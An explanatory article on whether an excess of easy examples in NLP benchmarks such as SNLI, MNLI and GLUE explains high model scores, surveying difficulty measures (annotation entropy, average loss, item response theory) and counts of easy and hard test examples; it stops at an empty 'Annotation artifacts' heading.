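# The excess of easy examples in NLP benchmarks and whether it explains high model scores

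## The claim and the background it needs

Researchers score language models by counting how many questions they answer correctly from a fixed set with known answers. In many of the sets used in natural language processing (NLP), easy questions outnumber hard ones. In *HuCurl*, Elgaar and Amiri (2023) suggested that this excess might explain two findings about language models. The first is that models match human scores on complex language tasks. The second, which Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) reported in *UnNatural Language Inference*, is word-order insensitivity, meaning that models often keep their answer when the words of the input are shuffled.

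The suggestion is one sentence in section 3.4 of the paper. Elgaar and Amiri sorted the examples in four datasets into easy, medium and hard groups, based on either how much annotators disagreed about an example's label or a model's average error on the example during training. Most of the datasets were "highly imbalanced across difficulty groups", usually with more easy examples than hard ones, but ChaosNLI was balanced. They wrote that such disparities "would perhaps explain" the two findings.

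The rest of the paper is about curriculum learning, the study of how to order a model's training examples. Elgaar and Amiri presented the paper in July 2023 at the Toronto meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their method gives each difficulty group a weight that rises or falls during training, and searches for the weights that produce the most accurate model. They did not compare models with people or shuffle any sentences.

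The paper doesn't directly test its suggestion that easy examples explain high scores, but some of its other results are relevant. It includes small versions of three of the datasets with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard examples. For one of them, SNLI, accuracy with ordinary training was 87.9% on the full version and 79.4% on the balanced version. This drop is consistent with the suggestion, but the balanced version has at most 2,300 examples and the full one about 39,000. Models trained on less data usually do worse, so we can't separate the effects of difficulty and size from these numbers. The paper offers the suggestion only as an aside and qualifies it with "perhaps", so the lack of a dedicated experiment is reasonable.

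### How a model gets its score

A benchmark is a dataset, or a collection of datasets, that researchers share to compare models. Its makers usually divide it into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back for scoring. Overall accuracy is the share of test examples the model answers correctly, with every example counting equally. The human baseline is the score people get on the same test.

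The models behind the two findings mostly learned in two stages. Developers first trained them on large amounts of ordinary text, then fine-tuned them by continuing the training on the benchmark's own training set. In *BERT* (2018), which introduced one of the best-known models of this type, fine-tuning added a single new layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into one score per possible label. Three passes through each task's training examples were then enough for the model to do very well on test examples of the same kind. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), fine-tuned models for one task generally reach human level on held-out examples from the same source, but BERT's accuracy dropped significantly when the test examples came from elsewhere.

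The task is natural language inference (NLI). A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" to explain the task to the people who wrote the hypotheses.

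- "There are animals outdoors" must be true if the premise is, so the label is entailment.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, since the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, but the premise leaves the matter open. The label is neutral.

Bowman and colleagues had five people label a portion of their data. All five agreed that "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". For the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. A researcher who measures difficulty by disagreement would call the soccer pair easy and the umbrella pair hard.

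### The datasets

Most of the evidence on this claim comes from three natural language inference (NLI) datasets and one collection of tasks. Bowman and colleagues built one of the datasets, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). It has about 570,000 pairs, each made up of a photo caption and a hypothesis that a crowdworker wrote to go with it.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI as a successor to SNLI. MNLI has 433,000 sentence pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports and fiction. The researchers built it partly because they thought SNLI was not demanding enough, since the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy. A model close to the best on SNLI scored 86.7% on that dataset and 72.2% on MNLI, although human annotators agreed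 with one another about equally often on both.

To build ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019) asked people to write hypotheses that a current model would get wrong, in three rounds, each against a stronger model. Other people checked the labels, and the test sets contain only verified examples that the model got wrong. RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, scored 92.6% on SNLI and 53.7% on ANLI after training on both, where guessing would give 33%. One of the newer language models tested in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) scored 77.9% on ANLI, higher than its score on MNLI, so at least part of ANLI's difficulty was specific to the models its writers had tried to fool.

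GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tasks, including MNLI, drawn from existing datasets. Its headline score is the plain average of the task scores, so a task with 146 test examples counts as much as MNLI with 20,000. But within each task, every example counts equally, whatever its difficulty.

GLUE is also probably the benchmark Elgaar and Amiri had in mind when they referred to human-level performance, though they cite no particular result. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) set GLUE's human baseline at 87.1, using non-expert crowdworkers who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GLUE's harder successor, reports that the best model scored 88.4 by early July of that year.

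### From class imbalance to difficulty imbalance

The suggestion is related to a familiar problem, class imbalance, in which some labels are much more common than others. Suppose that 95 of every 100 emails are legitimate and 5 are spam. A classifier that labels every email "legitimate" has an accuracy of 95% but catches no spam. *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (Henning, Beluch and colleagues, 2022) points out that accuracy mostly reflects performance on the common labels. The usual remedy is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each label, which is 50% for this classifier.

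In the test set of WNLI, a GLUE task about working out what a pronoun refers to, 65% of the examples have the same label. For a long time systems made no real progress on the task, and many teams that submitted to GLUE entered that label for every example.

Class imbalance cannot explain high scores on SNLI or MNLI. The people who wrote the examples had to supply one hypothesis for each label, so the labels are almost evenly distributed. Williams and colleagues found that always choosing the most common label scores 34.3% on SNLI and about 36% on MNLI. Any imbalance in these datasets must be in something other than the labels.

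A dataset can also be imbalanced in difficulty, with unequal numbers of examples across difficulty groups, even when its labels are perfectly even. Pukowski and Lu (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, drew the same parallel for images. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they counted 13 easy images for every hard one. Their networks classified 97–98% of the easy test images correctly, but only 18–28% of the hard ones. At that ratio, overall accuracy is roughly 92%, while balanced accuracy, calculated over the two difficulty groups instead of the labels, is about 60%. Some of this gap results from how Pukowski and Lu defined hard images, which were those that networks misclassified at a particular point in training. Even so, high accuracy on a large easy group can almost completely hide failure on a small hard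 one.

The parallel with class imbalance fails in one respect. A spam filter can score well on imbalanced data by giving every message the most common label, whatever the message contains. A model can't exploit a surplus of easy examples this way, because "easy" isn't a label it can give as an answer. It has to get the easy examples right, so a high score on a mostly easy test still reflects real successes, but it doesn't establish that the model does well on hard examples.

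### Imbalance in the test set and in the training set

Test imbalance, meaning an uneven mix of easy and hard examples in the data used for scoring, affects how much each difficulty level counts toward the score but doesn't change the model. Training imbalance does change the model, because standard training reduces the total error over all examples, so a larger group has more influence than a smaller one. Henning and colleagues give this as the reason classifiers fit rare labels less well.

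A benchmark's training and test sets can contain different mixes of examples. WNLI's training set has equal numbers of both labels, but 65% of its test set has the same label. ANLI's sets differ in difficulty, because the training set includes examples that the model of the time answered correctly and the test sets exclude them. More often, the training and test sets have similar mixes. Elgaar and Amiri, for example, divided their tweets and Reddit posts at random, which leaves about the same mix in each set.

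It is less clear how far the analogy with rare labels carries over to training. When Pukowski and Lu trained networks on only the hard images in MNIST, adding 3,000 easy ones raised accuracy on easy test images from 50–61% to 90–93%. When they started with only easy images and added all 5,000 hard ones, accuracy on hard test images rose only from 14–19% to 18–28%. This suggests that hard examples are difficult to learn as well as scarce, and that balancing the number of easy and hard examples would not close the accuracy gap. However, these results come from small images and may not hold for sentences.

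Elgaar and Amiri did not say whether they meant an imbalance in the test data or in the training data. Test imbalance is the natural reading for human-level scores, because it could make a model look closer to people than it is. Either kind could explain word-order insensitivity. A test set might consist mostly of examples that can be solved without word order, or a model trained on a set full of such examples might never learn to use word order.

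### Earlier versions of the worry

Others had raised the general concern before 2023. In *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017) asked whether a model has really solved anything if it does well because a dataset is all easy. They had difficulty estimates for 180 SNLI pairs, based on answers from about 1,000 people, and they trained three kinds of neural network on the task. All three were more likely to be right on the pairs that people found easier. Lalor and colleagues found this surprising, since networks and people won't necessarily find the same sentences hard.

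A year later, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) came closer to Elgaar and Amiri's later point in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They argued that when a test set contains many easy examples, a model can get by on pattern matching, and its score hides how much hard language understanding the task requires. In one test, they added the empty phrase "and true is true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Their best model's score fell from 74.2% to 47.2%. The drop is good evidence of pattern matching but weaker evidence about easy examples, because they altered the test examples and did not sort them by difficulty.

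The concern about easy examples has persisted with newer benchmarks. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark score as a model's average performance over the spread of difficulty in the questions. They found that 10 of 25 current benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, coding and medicine, depart strongly from an even spread. Their measure responds equally to an excess of hard questions and an excess of easy ones, so this result doesn't by itself show that those 10 benchmarks are too easy.

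### What has to be true

Elgaar and Amiri observed an imbalance and named two findings that it might explain. Connecting the imbalance to those findings requires four more facts.

1. **Test sets are mostly easy.** Elgaar and Amiri calculated average error on training examples, and scores come from test examples.
2. **Models do worse on hard examples.** If a model were equally accurate on every difficulty group, the mix would have no effect on its score.
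3. **People's lead over models lies in the hard examples.** People and models take the same test, and a surplus of easy examples can raise both scores. It hides a human advantage only if that advantage is concentrated where the examples are few.
4. **Easy examples are the ones that a model can answer without word order.** Such examples are order-redundant: the words alone, in any order, are enough to recover the label. Nothing in the idea of an easy example ensures this. Any reader can see that "the dog bit the man" does not entail "the man bit the dog", and the two sentences contain exactly the same words.

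## How examples are sorted into easy and hard

To sort a dataset by difficulty, researchers score each example and then choose the cutoffs between easy and hard. The scores differ mainly in whether they are based on people's answers, a model's errors, or the wording alone. The cutoffs matter as much as the score, because moving them can create or remove an imbalance between easy and hard examples without any change to the data.

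### Annotation entropy

Annotation entropy measures how much annotators disagree about an example's label. The only input is their votes. If $p_c$ is the fraction of annotators who chose label $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Labels that nobody chose add nothing to the sum. If five annotators all agree, the only fraction is 1, and since $\ln 1 = 0$, the entropy is 0. A four-to-one split gives $-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 0.50$. With three possible labels, as in NLI, five votes can produce only five values:

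| Split of five votes | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 0.67 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.95 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.05 |

The soccer pair from SNLI therefore scores 0, and the umbrella pair scores 0.95.

Elgaar and Amiri had five votes for about 36,700 of their SNLI examples and four votes for another 2,600. Some of their tweets and Reddit posts may have had only three votes, which can split in just three ways if we ignore which label got which share. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per example, which can split among three labels in 884 ways, counted the same way.

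The score is also noisy when there are few votes. Suppose that 80% of annotators would choose the same label for an example. Five annotators picked at random will all choose that label about a third of the time ($0.8^5 = 0.33$), and the example will then look as easy as one that nobody would dispute.

A larger sample would fix the noise, but disagreement still isn't quite the same as difficulty. In one SNLI pair, people are watching a tournament in a stadium in the premise and sitting outside on the grass in the hypothesis. The official label is contradiction, but Lalor and colleagues point out that some stadiums have lawn seating, so a reader could reasonably choose another label. More careful reading won't resolve this ambiguity. Conversely, a long sum that everyone eventually gets right takes effort, but its entropy is 0.

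### Average loss

Loss measures a model's error on one example. In classification it is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.05 when $p$ is 95%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 3.00 when it is 5%.

To get a difficulty score from this, Elgaar and Amiri trained an ordinary model on each dataset with no curriculum. Training lasted ten epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training set. They recorded the loss of every training example at half-epoch intervals, which gave twenty readings, and took the mean:

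$$\bar{\ell}_i = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20} \ell_i^{(t)}$$

The mean loss is lower for examples that the model learns quickly. Suppose the loss is measured twenty times during training. An example with a loss of 1.10, then 0.40, then 0.05 for the remaining eighteen measurements has a mean of 0.12. An example that stays at 1.10 for ten measurements before dropping to 0.05 has a mean of 0.58, although both finish with the same loss.

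Elgaar and Amiri took the idea of averaging from *Curriculum Learning by Dynamic Instance Hardness* (Zhou, Wang and Bilmes, 2020). A single measurement of an example's hardness is noisy, partly because training involves chance, and Zhou, Wang and Bilmes found that a measure built up over time was more stable. They also found that an example's hardness early in training predicted its hardness later.

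Averaging doesn't remove the error caused by memorisation. A network that sees the same examples ten times can memorise some of the answers, so its later loss may be low even on examples it would have got wrong in a test. Elgaar and Amiri (2023) raised this problem in *Ling-CL*, and used the loss on held-out examples to work out which features of a text make it hard for a model.

### Confidence and variability

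Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, also followed each example through training, but they kept two numbers per example. Confidence is the mean probability that the model gives to the correct label over $E$ epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability:

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_i^{(e)} \qquad\qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_i^{(e)} - \hat{\mu}_i\right)^2}$$

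They plotted confidence against variability and named three regions of the plot. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy-to-learn", those with low confidence and low variability are "hard-to-learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous".

Average loss depends on both confidence and variability. If the probability of the correct label alternates between 0.1 and 0.9, confidence is 0.5 and variability is 0.4. If it stays at 0.5, confidence is still 0.5 but variability is 0. The average loss is 1.20 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, because loss rises steeply as the probability of the correct label approaches 0.

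The scores are fairly stable when the same kind of model is retrained from a different random start. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, the average correlation between runs was at least 0.75. The same example may fall in a different region with a different kind of model.

Swayamdipta and colleagues also found that many hard-to-learn examples have the wrong label. In one WinoGrande sentence, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy because one of them was careless. The dataset's answer is Amy, but it should be Cynthia. A model that reads the sentence correctly will get a high loss on it, so some of a model's apparent failures on "hard" examples are really labeling errors. Mislabeled examples are also a problem when difficulty is measured by average loss.

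### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing. The input is a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question. From this table, software estimates an ability $\theta_j$ for every test-taker and a difficulty $b_i$ for every question at the same time, by looking for the values that best fit the answers. The one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, gives the probability that test-taker $j$ gets question $i$ right as

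$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. One unit more ability raises it to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

The two-parameter version adds a discrimination value $a_i$, which sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

With $a_i = 2$, the same one-unit differences give 88% and 12%. Both formulas imply that a very weak test-taker almost never answers correctly, which is false for multiple choice, where guessing among three labels succeeds a third of the time. Lalor and colleagues therefore used a three-parameter version, which adds a floor $c_i$ for guessing:

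$$P_{ij} = c_i + \frac{1 - c_i}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

The difficulty estimates look sensible. The premise "A little girl eating a sucker" with the hypothesis "A child eating candy" has a difficulty of −2.74, while the stadium pair has a difficulty of 0.51.

The test-takers can be people, as they were for Lalor and colleagues, or models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected published results from more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets and fitted the one-parameter version to them. They then tested newer models whose results had not been used in the estimates. The newer models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest examples to the hardest, so the difficulty scores captured something that many models share.

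The method needs far more answers per question than most datasets have. When every test-taker answers every question, the one-parameter version ranks questions in the same order as their plain error rates, so it adds little to the ranking. It helps more when different test-takers answer different questions.

The scale also has no natural zero. If we add 1 to every ability and every difficulty, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. A difficulty of −2 means a question is easy for these particular test-takers, and the formula does not set a cutoff for "easy."

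### Word rarity and other features of the text

The simplest difficulty scores need neither annotators nor a model. A typical one is word rarity, which is based on how common each word is in a large collection of text, so an example full of uncommon words gets a high score. In *Ling-CL*, Elgaar and Amiri assembled 241 such indices, including sentence length and verb variation, the proportion of verbs that are distinct. On ANLI, a RoBERTa model became less accurate as verb variation rose.

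The weakness of these features is that they describe the text and not the task. "The dog bit the man" has short, common words, but its meaning still depends on word order.

Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, tested how well such features correlate with other measures on SNLI. Word rarity had a correlation of 0.04 with annotation entropy and 0.02 with average loss, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. All the task-independent features combined accounted for less than 5% of the variation in entropy and less than 10% of the variation in any of the model-based scores. Word rarity is therefore not a useful way to pick out hard examples on SNLI. Other datasets may differ, since *Ling-CL* reports that the indices that best predict loss vary from task to task.

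### Where to cut the scale

Once every example has a score, there are several ways to form three groups. Quantile cuts put the lowest-scoring third of the examples in the easy group and the highest-scoring third in the hard group, so the groups are equal in size. Dividing the scale into three equal intervals allows the groups to differ in size. So does K-means, a clustering method that finds three centres and assigns each example to the nearest one.

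Quantile cuts don't give equal groups when many examples have the same score. Such ties are unavoidable in a large dataset when entropy is computed from five votes, because only a few values are possible. In an invented dataset of 1,000 examples, 600 have a 5–0 vote, 250 a 4–1 vote, 100 a 3–2 vote and 50 a 3–1–1 vote. The highest possible entropy with three labels is 1.10.

| Rule | Easy | Medium | Hard |
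|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps from 0 to 1.10 | 600 | 350 | 50 |
| Quantiles, splitting ties at random | 333 | 334 | 333 |
| Quantiles, keeping ties together | 600 | 250 | 150 |

All three rows use the same data. The second rule makes the groups equal in size, but only by putting 267 unanimous examples in the medium group and 333 others with the same score in the easy group.

Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten groups of equal size, so their method could not reveal an imbalance, however skewed the scores were. Elgaar and Amiri's method in *HuCurl* is less clear, because they first say that the groups can come from percentiles or K-means and later say that they partitioned each dataset at quantiles. Quantile cuts should give equal groups, which would contradict the imbalance they report and make their balanced versions of the datasets unnecessary.

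Elgaar and Amiri's figure shows the cut points as vertical lines over the distributions of entropy and loss, but the caption doesn't give the rule used to choose them. The instructions for running their code don't show which rule was used either, because the code accepts either a column of scores or groups made in advance.

Ties could explain the contradiction for entropy. They would also explain why ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per example, was the only balanced dataset. Elgaar and Amiri attribute an unusual result for the entropy-based groups on the full SNLI set to a shortage of hard examples. The loss-based groups did not have that result, as we would expect from quantile cuts, since loss values almost never tie.

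Alternatively, "quantiles" may have loosely meant equal steps. Elgaar and Amiri define their difficulty scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so cutting that scale at one third and two thirds would produce groups of unequal size for both measures.

True quantile cuts on average loss would have given almost exactly equal groups, so any imbalance in the loss-based groups must come from a different rule. Tied scores or cuts at equal intervals could produce a surplus of easy examples, but only if many examples had low scores, so the imbalance probably reflects something real about the data. But the group sizes still depend on the rule, so "more easy examples than hard ones" has no definite meaning without a stated rule.

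### The circularity of loss

Average loss has another problem as an explanation for high scores. Models are trained to lower their loss, so if training works, most examples end up with low loss.

Saying that most examples have low loss is largely another way of saying that the model scores well, so it can't explain the high score. With three labels, a model that gives the correct label a probability above one half always chooses it, so every example with a loss below 0.69 is a correct answer. The model can choose the correct label only if it gives that label a probability of at least one third, so every correct answer has a loss of 1.10 or less. Therefore, if 90% of test examples have a loss below 0.69, accuracy is at least 90%, and if accuracy is 90%, at least 90% of the examples have a loss of 1.10 or less.

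Elgaar and Amiri's measure is only partly circular. It uses training examples instead of test examples, and it averages over all of training, so an example can get a high difficulty score because the model was slow to learn it. But a dataset that the model fits quickly will still look mostly easy, whether because the data is simple or because the model is capable.

Comparisons between groups are circular in the same way. A model will nearly always do worse on the examples where its own loss was highest, so finding that it does tells us very little. Swayamdipta and colleagues avoid this confusion by defining all their terms relative to a particular model. They call an example "easy-to-learn" if RoBERTa learned it easily, though a weaker model might not.

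One way to avoid this problem is to sort examples by the scores of one set of models and test a different set, as Kordi and colleagues did. A drop in accuracy on the hard group is then a real finding, although models with similar training may share the same weaknesses. Annotation entropy avoids the problem more completely because the annotators voted without reference to a model. It is therefore the better basis for testing Elgaar and Amiri's suggestion, as long as the examples people disagree on are also hard for models.

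### Whether human and model difficulty agree

Human difficulty and model difficulty agree somewhat for the models that the suggestion is about. The networks that Lalor and colleagues trained followed human difficulty, with some exceptions. Elgaar and Amiri cite a study of ChaosNLI in which model accuracy rose with annotator agreement.

Toborek and colleagues compared annotation entropy with model loss and confidence on 3,647 SNLI examples, training BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 ten times each. Entropy correlated at 0.24 with average loss and −0.30 with confidence. Both correlations have the expected sign, but squaring them shows that entropy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in loss and 9% in confidence. The true relationship may be stronger, because they had only four votes per example, which makes the entropy score coarse and weakens any correlation. Even so, the number of easy examples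 by one measure is a poor guide to the number by the other.

Work on newer language models mostly finds weak or moderate agreement too. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The average rank correlation between these estimates and the difficulty calculated from real test-takers' results was 0.28. It was 0.41 for SAT mathematics and only 0.13 for the medical exam. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1, with a correlation of 0.34 against 0.44.

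Li and colleagues also estimated how hard the questions were for the models themselves, by fitting the one-parameter formula to the models' own answers. These estimates agreed with human difficulty even less than the models' predictions of what students would find hard. Many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, because if most models answer nearly everything correctly, there are few errors to rank the questions by.

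*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports a similar bias in difficulty estimates for a reading and writing test. All the language models had trouble identifying the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. Language models' ratings are therefore a doubtful substitute for people's answers when researchers want to know how much of a benchmark people would find easy.

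Kordi and colleagues compared their model-based difficulties with school grade, expert ratings, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak, and they were inconsistent. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08 on the harder MATH dataset. However, these measures only approximate human difficulty. A question with a long answer isn't necessarily hard for people, for example, so the weak correlations don't show that people and models would fail on different questions.

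Human ratings of competition mathematics did better. In *RIDE* (2025), models tended to do worse on the problems people rated harder, with a rank correlation of −0.52 between rated difficulty and the average accuracy of language models. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores on text-embedding tasks, which involve representing the meaning of a text as numbers. But that figure compares 19 combinations of task and language, so people and models could still disagree about which examples within a task are hard, and difficulty groups depend on agreement at that level.

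The most direct evidence on annotator disagreement comes from *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that grade pupils' short answers. How well human graders agreed with one another on a question did not reliably predict how well a model's grades matched theirs. According to the paper, human graders disagree when an answer or the marking scheme is ambiguous, while models often make mistakes for other reasons, such as children's spelling. Grading is very different from NLI, but the same could happen there. Annotators might disagree about a pair of sentences because it is vague, while a model might get it wrong because of an unusual phrase.

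Some evidence suggests that larger models agree more closely with people about which examples are hard. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) examines garden-path sentences, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", which lead readers into a wrong interpretation partway through. Models and people ranked six types of these sentences similarly by difficulty, regardless of model size. Larger models also came closer to people's rankings of individual items. Garden-path sentences are a special case, because researchers design them around one known source of human confusion, whereas SNLI pairs can be hard for many unrelated reasons.

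## How uneven the datasets are and why

Elgaar and Amiri's evidence for the imbalance is a figure in *HuCurl* that plots the distributions of entropy and loss in SNLI, ChaosNLI, a set of tweets about drinking and a set of Reddit posts about cancer. The figure covers training examples, whereas scores come from test examples. Other researchers have counted easy and hard examples in test sets. In NLI test sets, the easy examples consistently outnumber the hard ones, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the method.

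*HuCurl* doesn't state how many examples each group has, but its balanced versions of the datasets give a lower limit. Each has 1,700 to 2,300 examples, a third of them from each group, so no group can have had fewer than about 570. The Reddit training set has only 2,200 posts. If the balanced version came from those, the largest group had at most about half of them, a fairly mild imbalance. SNLI could be far more uneven. If its balanced version includes every hard example available, hard examples were at most 2% of the full set. However, Elgaar and Amiri may have left some out to keep the balanced sets similar in size.

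### Counts in NLI test sets

In *How Hard is this Test Set?*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2024) sorted the test examples in SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that they treated as NLI by pairing each claim with its evidence. For each dataset, they trained one RoBERTa model on the full test examples and another on the hypotheses alone. They wanted to see how readily the model learned each example, so it didn't matter that training on a test set makes a model's score meaningless.

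They took four numbers per example from each of the two models: confidence, variability, the share of epochs in which the model chose the correct label, and the average margin between its score for the correct label and its highest score for a wrong one. They then clustered the examples into three groups using all eight numbers, without fixed cutoffs, and named the groups easy, ambiguous and hard, from highest to lowest average confidence.

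| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard | Easy examples per hard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 6,889 (70%) | 1,725 (18%) | 1,210 (12%) | 5.7 |
| MNLI | 7,381 (75%) | 1,420 (14%) | 1,014 (10%) | 7.3 |
| FEVER | 10,083 (50%) | 4,903 (25%) | 5,012 (25%) | 2.0 |

These counts are the best available evidence that test sets are mostly easy, but the exact shares are unreliable. Cosma and colleagues repeated the sorting with a different model, DeBERTa. On the new SNLI groups, RoBERTa scored 95% on the easy examples and 63% on the hard ones, as expected. But it scored 98% on the ambiguous examples, which were supposed to be harder than the easy ones.

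They also applied the method to the training sets. SNLI was 53% easy and 13% hard, while MNLI was 41% easy and 15% hard, with a slightly larger group, 43%, classed as ambiguous. SNLI's training and test pairs come from the same collection process, so the drop in its easy share from 70% in the test set to 53% in the training set probably reflects the clustering more than the data. The hard share barely changes, so it is safer to conclude that hard examples are a small minority than to rely on any particular figure for the easy ones.

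In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) counted a narrower kind of easy example. They searched the training hypotheses for words and short phrases that nearly always go with one label. In SNLI, for instance, 99.7% of the hypotheses with the word "Nobody" are contradictions. They called a test example easy if every such phrase in its hypothesis points to the correct label, and hard if every one points to a wrong label. They left out examples with no such phrase or with phrases that conflict.

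In one of their hard examples, the premise is about a man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis begins "A gentleman with no chest hair". The word "no" suggests a contradiction, but the correct label is entailment.

On SNLI, the two groups have 1,760 and 327 examples. The paper lists the smaller number as the easy group, but this must be a mistake. Liu and colleagues kept only phrases that match their label in more than 80% of training examples, so the phrases should match the label about that often in the test set too, and 1,760 is 84% of the total. The MNLI numbers fit this reading. In its two development sets, the larger group has 1,032 and 1,085 examples and the smaller has 410 and 371. The larger group is therefore 72% and 75% of the total, just above the 70% threshold used for MNLI.

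By the same arithmetic, an 80% threshold would produce roughly four or more easy examples for every hard one, so the ratio reveals little about SNLI. Coverage is more informative. The two groups make up only 21% of the test set, so most SNLI examples have no phrase that gives the label away so strongly, or have phrases that conflict. But nearly all training pairs contain at least a weak hint. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 50% and removed every training pair with such a phrase, only 4% remained.

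### A comparison of 29 datasets

An excess of easy examples is less common outside NLI. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, put 29 English datasets on a single difficulty scale. They ran 18 models, each at five points in its training, and fitted the three-parameter formula to the resulting 90 answers per test example.

SNLI, MNLI and the reading-comprehension dataset MCScript had dense clusters of easy examples. Cosmos QA, MC-TACO, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge consisted mostly of hard examples. Most of the remaining datasets had a wide spread of difficulty. ANLI had many hard examples, as its builders intended.

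The choice of datasets affects this result. Vania and colleagues wanted tests that could still tell strong models apart, so they left out any dataset on which the best model beat people by more than three points. That rule would have removed some of the easiest benchmarks.

The choice of models also affects which examples count as hard. Twelve of the 18 were RoBERTa models trained on only 1 million to 1 billion words, and four of the five versions of each model came from partway through its training. An example that most of these models get wrong isn't necessarily hard for a good model. The large RoBERTa model scored 77% on WinoGrande and 79% on Cosmos QA, even though both datasets count as mostly hard. The finding about SNLI and MNLI is more secure, because an example that nearly all of these models get right is easy.

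### Sentences written in a hurry

Much of the imbalance in SNLI and MNLI probably comes from how people wrote the examples. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) suggests that crowdworkers relied on a few simple strategies to quickly write the three hypotheses for each premise.

- **Entailment:** "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The writer has removed the genders and replaced the people with a rough count.
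- **Neutral:** "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The writer has added a motive that the premise doesn't mention.
- **Contradiction:** "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The writer has negated something in the premise.

The instructions may have encouraged these habits. SNLI's workers saw an example about two dogs in a field, in which the entailed hypothesis is about "animals outdoors" and the neutral one adds the purpose "to catch a stick". In the finished dataset, "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most typical of entailment, and purpose clauses are a sign of the neutral label.

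Even the length of a hypothesis is a clue to its label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five words or fewer are entailments. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% use only words that appear in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) similarly argue that the standard approach to crowdsourcing, which gives writers simple guidelines and some freedom, tends to produce "repetitive, easy cases". Bowman led the creation of SNLI, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier method.

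Cosma and colleagues found many pairs of unrelated sentences in SNLI's easy group. In one pair, a woman is running in a park and a man is cooking at home. SNLI labels the pair a contradiction, which they consider a mistake because both sentences could be true. A model that learns to answer "contradiction" whenever two sentences are unrelated will get these pairs right but mislabel some neutral pairs. The boundary between contradiction and neutral causes enough disagreement that *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), a later study of NLI data collection, avoids it by asking only whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

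In MNLI, the easy group consists largely of paraphrases and plain negations, such as "it gets it" followed by "it doesn't get it". The hard groups in both datasets have subtler pairs that share few words, such as "standing on a tree log" and "crossing the stream".

### Annotation artifacts

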